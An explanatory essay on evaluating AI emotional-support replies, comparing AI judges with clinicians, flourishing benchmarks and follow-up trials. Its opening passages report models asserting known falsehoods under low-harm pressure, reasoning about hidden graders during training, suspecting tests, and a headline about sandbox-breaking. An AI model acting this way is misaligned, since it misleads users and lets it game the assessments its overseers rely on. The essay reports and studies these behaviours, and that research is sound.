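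Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, that the model's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm got worse in some respects. It says it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on Claude.ai. Other companies' products that use the model don't automatically include those instructions, so the fix reaches fewer people than a change in training would have. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low, as it probably would with undeserved praise for a poem.

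The Mythos 5.1 card also addresses whether models in training think about who is grading them. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts and flagged any in which the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. It could count only reasoning that the model wrote out. The rate was around 5 per cent at the end of training in the environments that train helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, compared with more than half at the start in long programming tasks. Anthropic is more worried by such reasoning in the former, despite the lower rate, because a model that knows its values are being assessed could undermine the assessment. Most flagged transcripts involved no cheating, but a model that considers what a grader of emotional support wants to see has moved towards writing for that grader.

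Before publishing its account of Claude, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented them. The model's review described the draft as accurate and "unusually candid" but listed several omissions, including one borderline result on sensitive content. Anthropic published the criticism and explained the omissions. Companies don't have to be this open, but readers still have only Anthropic's and Claude's accounts of what the internal discussions contained.

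*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* reports that Opus 4.7's sycophancy score was close to those of OpenAI's models and noticeably better than those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Each score runs from 1 to 10 and combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is. Anthropic produced all the scores with Petri, a tool whose scenarios and grading it had designed. Because Petri is public, Anthropic's rivals can rerun the comparison with a different judge, which is a more useful check than a second set of self-reported figures.

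A falling score can also mean that the standard is wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes some slippage in the safeguard results of the models Anthropic released in November 2026, but suspects that much of the time "Fable 5.2 is right and the rubric is wrong". As models improve, their answers may depart from a fixed rubric for good reasons, for example by leaving out a referral the person doesn't need. He does not go through the transcripts, however, and a developer who accepted his suspicion too readily could use it to dismiss any decline.

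The tests may be getting less informative. Outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Such a model might recognise a test in which an invented user describes a marital quarrel over dozens of exchanges. Tests that continue real conversations from partway through should be harder to detect, but those conversations come only from people who chose to send feedback.

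## Judges' verdicts compared with clinicians' ratings and people's later lives

Anthropic has mostly checked Claude's advice with other Claude models. Clinicians can give a more independent check, since they have watched people respond to good and bad support and have no stake in one company's phrasing. But like the AI judges, a clinician who scores a written reply usually hasn't met the person who received it, and doesn't learn what that person did next.

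### Four judges and three experts

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, paired each of 1,000 messages in which people described a problem with ten replies, one from a human and nine from language models. Most of the material came from real counselling, although ChatGPT had reworded part of it. Three experts with formal psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes without knowing who had written them. Four AI judges also scored them: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models.

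The researchers averaged the scores that each of the nine models received over all the conversations, then compared each judge's averages with the experts' in two ways. Consistency measures whether the judge separates good models from bad ones as the experts do, ignoring any constant difference in generosity. Absolute agreement also counts that difference against the judge. For one judge and the experts, the two measures are

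consistency = (R − E) / (R + E)

absolute agreement = (R − E) / (R + E + 2(J − E)/n),

where R reflects how much the models differ from each other, J how far apart the judge's and the experts' overall averages are, E the disagreement left over, and n the number of models. Suppose the experts give three models 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. Then R is 2, J is 1.5 and E is 0, so consistency is a perfect 1 but absolute agreement is 0.67.

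The table gives the range across the four judges. Inflation is the judge's average score minus the experts'.

| Attribute | Consistency with experts | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
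| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges did best on whether a reply offered useful information and next steps, and they inflated empathy scores most. Their consistency on empathy appears high but is very uncertain, because there were only nine models to compare. Claude's figure of 0.91 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

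On safety, the judges inflated scores only slightly but ranked the models poorly. This may be partly because the experts' average safety ratings were close together, from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, and small errors can change the order of such close scores. The poor ranking still matters to developers, because unsafe replies are rare in training too, and they rely on the judge to find them.

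If a judge added the same 0.7 points to every reply, the inflation would do no harm in training, since a constant bonus cancels out of the reward. But GPT-4o's empathy scores averaged 4.78 on a scale that stops at 5, which left it little room to score a better reply higher. Because GRPO rescales the remaining differences, a single 4 among seven 5s would count heavily against the reply that got it, even if the lower score was a random error.

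Averages over 1,000 conversations also hide how often a judge gets a single reply wrong, and training depends on judgments of single replies. Claude's mean squared error on empathy was 1.18. About 0.41 of this comes from scoring 0.64 points too high on average, and the remaining 0.77 corresponds to a typical error of nearly 0.9 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Some of that error probably comes from the experts' ratings, since experts are unlikely to agree perfectly with each other. Still, a judge can rank models well and be much worse at choosing between two replies to one person.

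The definitions of the attributes limit what these figures can show about flattery. The experts and the judges scored empathy as the warmth, validation and concern in a reply, and helpfulness as how well it could reduce distress. None of the seven attributes covers whether the validation was warranted. A reply calling the partner selfish would make the user with the forgotten anniversary feel validated and perhaps less distressed. A judge and a psychiatrist could both give that reply a 5 for empathy, and this would count as perfect agreement.

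### Judges that give top marks

Score inflation causes more trouble when the replies are good. She, Pereira and colleagues (2026) found this in *EmplifAI*, using Japanese dialogues between patients with chronic illnesses and a supporter. They had several models write dialogues for 100 situations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and groups of three crowd workers, who were not clinicians, scored the dialogues from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for the two strongest models.

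| Quality | OpenAI's o3-pro: judge | o3-pro: people | DeepSeek: judge | DeepSeek: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General empathy | 5.00 | 4.03 | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| Harmlessness | 5.00 | 4.21 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| Sense of security | 5.00 | 3.87 | 4.27 | 3.99 |

Crowd workers gave o3-pro good but not perfect scores, slightly below DeepSeek's on harmlessness and security. The judge had put o3-pro well ahead on all three measures. It also underrated two weaker Japanese models, giving one of them 2.47 for empathy when people gave it 3.27. The judge therefore exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models.

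Within each of the other models' dialogues, the judge's scores correlated with the crowd workers' at between 0.37 and 0.79. For o3-pro, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.16 on the four qualities where She and colleagues could calculate them. A judge that gives nearly every dialogue full marks can't show which ones people liked better. She and colleagues suspect that Gemini was too weak to assess a stronger model, and they advise against using a judge that the model under test could outperform. This is a concern for developers because a policy that improves during training may overtake its judge.

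She and colleagues also asked Gemini to explain its verdicts, then compared its explanations with the dialogues where it and the crowd workers differed most. Gemini rewarded politeness, accuracy and suitable advice. The crowd workers seemed to care more about whether the supporter acknowledged the patient's frustration without rushing to fix it. In one case, o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and said it was not too late to correct it. Some patients could feel this as pressure.

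It isn't clear who was right. Someone newly ashamed of neglecting their treatment may need to hear that the shame is understandable before advice can help. But the crowd workers were reading invented conversations, and may have preferred the kinder reply for the same reasons that raters in other studies preferred agreement. Patients' health a few months later would be better evidence, but no real patient received these replies.

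### Therapists' words and a model's

In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) used professionals as the standard of comparison. Mind Companion is an animated character that talks with therapy clients under a clinician's supervision. It uses acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which teaches people to accept difficult thoughts and act on their values. The researchers picked 320 emotionally charged moments from 45 recorded sessions with 15 clients and had GPT-5.2 write what the therapist might say next. OpenAI's o3-mini judged both GPT-5.2's replies and the therapists' own on a scale from 1 to 7.

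Eleven professionals, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, then scored the replies to ten of those moments without knowing who wrote each reply. The table compares their overall scores with the judge's for the same moments.

| Source of the reply | Judge | Experts | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.65 | 5.30 | 1.35 |
| Human therapist | 4.47 | 3.52 | 0.95 |

The judge and the experts both preferred the model's replies, and Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable for ranking but not for absolute scores. The correlations between judge and experts, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, seem to support this. But there were only ten pairs of replies, and the judge gave all ten of GPT-5.2's the maximum score for avoiding counterproductive content. The correlation on that quality must therefore come from pooling the model's replies with the therapists', and it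 mostly reflects the model's higher scores. A judge could always rank the model's replies above the therapists' and still be unable to tell the model's better replies from its worse ones, as training would require.

The judge was also most lenient about counterproductive content, scoring both sources about two points higher than the experts did. On the other qualities scored from 1 to 7, the difference was between 0.3 and 1.3 points. Badawi and colleagues found the judges least consistent on safety, so in both studies the weakness is in spotting what could hurt someone.

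The preference for GPT-5.2 may reflect how the replies read on the page more than how well they would work in therapy. The model's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' 30. A therapist in the room can nod or wait, and a short remark may be right at that moment but look thin on paper beside a full paragraph. Kamber and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model had an easier task than it would have in practice because it could read the therapist's real earlier replies.

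Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, got a similar result with answers that were originally written as text. They took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply, and paired one therapist's answer to each with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, and the researchers did not mention AI until the ratings were finished. Both groups rated the models' answers higher on clarity, support and respect. The therapists also rated them higher on professional acceptability, though with only 23 therapists, many of these differences would not remain significant after a strict statistical correction.

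Wang and colleagues then asked the therapists whether they would recommend such models to patients. About a quarter would do so for general information. For the kind of advice a person gets in therapy, 70 per cent said they were extremely unlikely to recommend them, and only 4 per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to. Some of this reluctance may be professional self-interest. But the therapists had also gone from rating a piece of writing to judging what might happen to a patient who relied on the model that wrote it, and they often cited the danger of incorrect or harmful content.

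A judge that matched the therapists' ratings would reflect their opinion of the writing but not their caution about its use. Wang and colleagues warn that the ratings record how people perceived the answers, and that a poorly rated answer could still be better for a patient. Expert ratings are still a kind of approval, though they improve on thumbs-up buttons because experts know more and aren't trying to win a dispute of their own.

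### A judge trained on experts' ratings

If existing judges disagree with experts, a developer can train one to agree. Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, using the expert ratings from the earlier comparison. They built their judge, TheraJudge, by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ratings for 8,000 conversations. They tested it on 2,000 others, chosen so that no test message closely resembled a training message.

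TheraJudge ranked models almost exactly as the experts did. The table compares its consistency on three attributes with the highest score any of the four general-purpose judges reached on each.

| Attribute | Best general-purpose judge | Qwen2.5-7B before training | TheraJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Empathy | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

Most of TheraJudge's gain was on the attributes where the general-purpose judges had done worst, so their trouble with safety doesn't seem to be an inherent limit of language models. Safety was still TheraJudge's weakest attribute, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.96.

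The improvement was smaller on single replies. TheraJudge's typical error was 0.82 points, compared with 1.17 for the same model before training and 0.96 for a version trained only to imitate the ratings. The test replies came from the same nine models and the same pool of ratings as the training replies. TheraJudge has therefore learned to score like one small group of experts, and Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the result holds for other clinicians or longer conversations.

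Rahman and colleagues then used the judge to improve replies instead of choosing among them. TheraJudge scored a draft, two copies of Qwen turned the low scores into criticisms and suggestions, and a Llama model rewrote the draft, for up to eight rounds. A clinician rated 267 replies before and after this process, without knowing which version was which. The average rose from 4.26 to 4.69 out of 5. Of the ratings that began at 3 or below, 94 per cent rose above 3, but only 76 per cent did for guidance.

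Some of that recovery would have happened anyway, because a low first rating is sometimes bad luck, and a second rating of an equally good reply would then tend to be higher. A fair test would have the clinician also rate a second, unrefined draft of the same replies. The result still fits what Kutasov and colleagues found at Anthropic, that using the constitution to rewrite answers changed a model much more than using a judge to select them. Two clinicians who checked the ratings of the refined replies agreed almost completely with the first clinician, which makes it less likely that the scores reflect one person's taste.

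When Rahman and colleagues trained the judge, they also weighted each attribute on the advice of professional therapists, giving empathy 0.25, safety 0.20 and guidance only 0.10. Other therapists might have chosen differently, particularly those who think that people in distress mostly need to be told what to do next.

### Benchmarks of flourishing

A few researchers have tried to grade models on the whole of a good life, beyond therapeutic skill. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, built for Gloo, a technology company that serves organisations "committed to human flourishing". It takes its definition of flourishing, a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's programme at Harvard. The benchmark's seven dimensions are character, close relationships,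 happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith.

VanderWeele's list contains the first five, plus financial stability to capture whether flourishing will last. He regards belonging to a religious community as one path to flourishing rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a separate dimension, citing the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, such as exam questions about anatomy or moral philosophy. For the open questions, such as what to do after overhearing a colleague's prejudiced remark, a judge plays an expert in each dimension and answers 25 yes-or-no questions about the reply, for example whether the person could act on it. Each yes adds or subtracts a weight, and promoting harm costs 100 points. The raw total x can range from −103 to 32.5. The judge's score is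 zero if x is negative, and otherwise

score = x · 100 / 32.5.

The relationships judge also scores a financial answer that mentions talking to one's family. The benchmark combines the scores for the seven dimensions using their geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, so one low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average.

The choice of dimensions therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score of the 28 models, at 72. Its seven scores were 87, 79, 43 (for faith), 88, 68, 66 and 83. If the benchmark followed VanderWeele's list, which leaves out faith, the same answers would score 78, the geometric mean of the other six scores.

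Hilliard and colleagues' own results also raise doubts about how well the judges could tell good advice from bad. The table compares o3 with Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, by the judges' scores on open questions and the share of factual questions each model answered correctly.

| Dimension | o3: judged advice | Llama 3.2 1B: judged advice | o3: factual questions | Llama 3.2 1B: factual questions |
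|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 92 | 88 | 78 | 23 |
| Relationships | 89 | 83 | 69 | 27 |
| Happiness | 56 | 58 | 89 | 41 |

The small model got fewer than a quarter of the health questions right, about what guessing would achieve with four options, yet the judges rated its health advice nearly as highly as o3's. Exam questions are harder than most requests for everyday advice, so the two models may be closer in the quality of their everyday advice than in their exam scores. It seems more likely that any fluent, well-meaning answer earns most of the credit on a list of yes-or-no questions about whether a reply is actionable and harmless.

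Only people could say which explanation is right, and Hilliard and colleagues leave the comparison of judges with human experts to future work. They also did not follow anyone who received the advice, and they note that testing whether people flourish because of it "would require a longitudinal study". The scores therefore describe how closely replies match the rubric, and they measure support for flourishing only if the rubric and the judge are both sound.

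### The same answers under a Christian standard

Gloo's researchers later ran a test to isolate the effect of how welfare is defined. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions and arithmetic of a revised, 807-question version of the benchmark and changed only the judges' roles and rubrics. Each judge now played a Christian expert. In the new rubrics, health meant stewardship of the body, relationships were covenants, and money was something to use in the service of others.

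Twenty leading models scored about 17 points lower under the Christian standard than under the general one, and 31 points lower on faith. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models are not neutral between worldviews. They describe a "Procedural Secularism" in which models avoid theological commitments, prioritize personal autonomy and use therapeutic language. They worry that repeated exposure to such responses shapes what people believe.

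Another interpretation is that the models did what their developers intended. Someone who asks how to allocate retirement savings and hasn't mentioned religion may not want an answer about stewardship, but a reply that omits it loses points under the Christian rubric even if it serves that person well. Skytland and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a score measures how well a reply matches one account of flourishing, not whether the reply is correct.

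Their result is more useful as a measurement of how much scores depend on the rubric. Changing the standard alone caused a 17-point drop, about the size of the gap between the best model and the 24th of 28 in the original benchmark. The two standards could also disagree about the anniversary quarrel. A judge that treats marriage as a covenant might reward a reply that urges forgiveness, while one that prioritizes autonomy might reward a reply that asks what the user wants from the relationship. Both replies could be free of flattery. Agreement between judges and experts can't settle which is better, because the experts would first have to share an account of welfare.

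A developer could let the user's convictions determine which rubric the judge applies, so that a Christian who wanted the Christian rubric would get it. This would follow the desire account of welfare. It would also give the judge a reason to reward answers that tell people what their convictions already imply, and an angry user may have convictions about selfish partners.

### Following people up

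Anderson and colleagues argue that the most important effects come after the conversation ends, but Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions only minutes after they read a reply. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. In a randomised trial with about 2,300 people in the United Kingdom, some participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group had a casual conversation with the model. Three-quarters of those who received advice later reported following it, but two to three weeks after the conversation they were no better off than the control group.

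Luettgau and colleagues also had an automated grader read the transcripts, and it found that the advice rarely broke good safety practice. Safe advice can still make no difference, and a single 20-minute conversation is a small event in most people's lives. But a developer who had only the grader's report would know that the advice was harmless by the grader's standards, not that it had failed to help. The trial also gives a reason to take errors seriously, since most people acted on the model's advice.

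Waiting weeks for every reward would be impractical, so some researchers have tried to simulate later outcomes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that a rater who scores an answer is guessing how things will turn out, and that the answer can influence the guess. For example, a shopping assistant that wrongly claims a television has some feature makes the customer expect to be satisfied. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first writes what would plausibly happen next, such as the customer taking the television home and finding the feature missing. The evaluator scores the answer only after reading this. In settings such as online shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate feedback.

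An AI judge could grade personal advice in the same way, by reading an imagined sequel to the conversation. In a shop, though, the facts that decide the sequel are on record, because the television either has the feature or doesn't. In a quarrel, the simulator has to guess them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreeable reply to the user with the forgotten anniversary leads to an outcome worth 8 if the partner has been cruel for years and 3 if not, and that the careful reply leads to outcomes worth 4 and 7. If the simulator puts the probability of cruelty at p, the expected scores are

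agreeable: 8p + 3(1 − p)

careful: 4p + 7(1 − p).

The agreeable reply wins when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.2 it loses 4.0 to 6.4, and at p = 0.7 it wins 6.5 to 4.9. Simulated hindsight makes the judge consider consequences, which is better than rewarding the reply that sounds kinder. But p comes from one person's account of another, and a simulator inclined to believe the user will predict futures in which agreeing turns out well. A simulator that learned from stories in which warm replies lead to reconciliation could also favour stock reassurance.

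Checking the simulator would require data on real outcomes, which would also show whether a judge's score predicts anything about a person's later life. Neither the comparisons with clinicians nor the two flourishing benchmarks test this. A test would not be technically difficult. Researchers could have a judge score each conversation, ask the participants about regret, relationships and well-being some weeks later, and see whether the scores predicted what participants reported any better than their own ratings at the time of the conversation.

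They would have to assign replies at random, because people with harder lives have harder conversations, and a judge that scores those conversations lower would seem to predict unhappiness even if its scores had nothing to do with how the replies affected people. They would also need many participants. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 between score and outcome with the usual statistical safeguards takes nearly 800 people, and the effect of one conversation may well be smaller than that. Luettgau and colleagues' trial was large enough to detect an effect of about this size, so a company that already collects ratings from millions of users could afford such a study.
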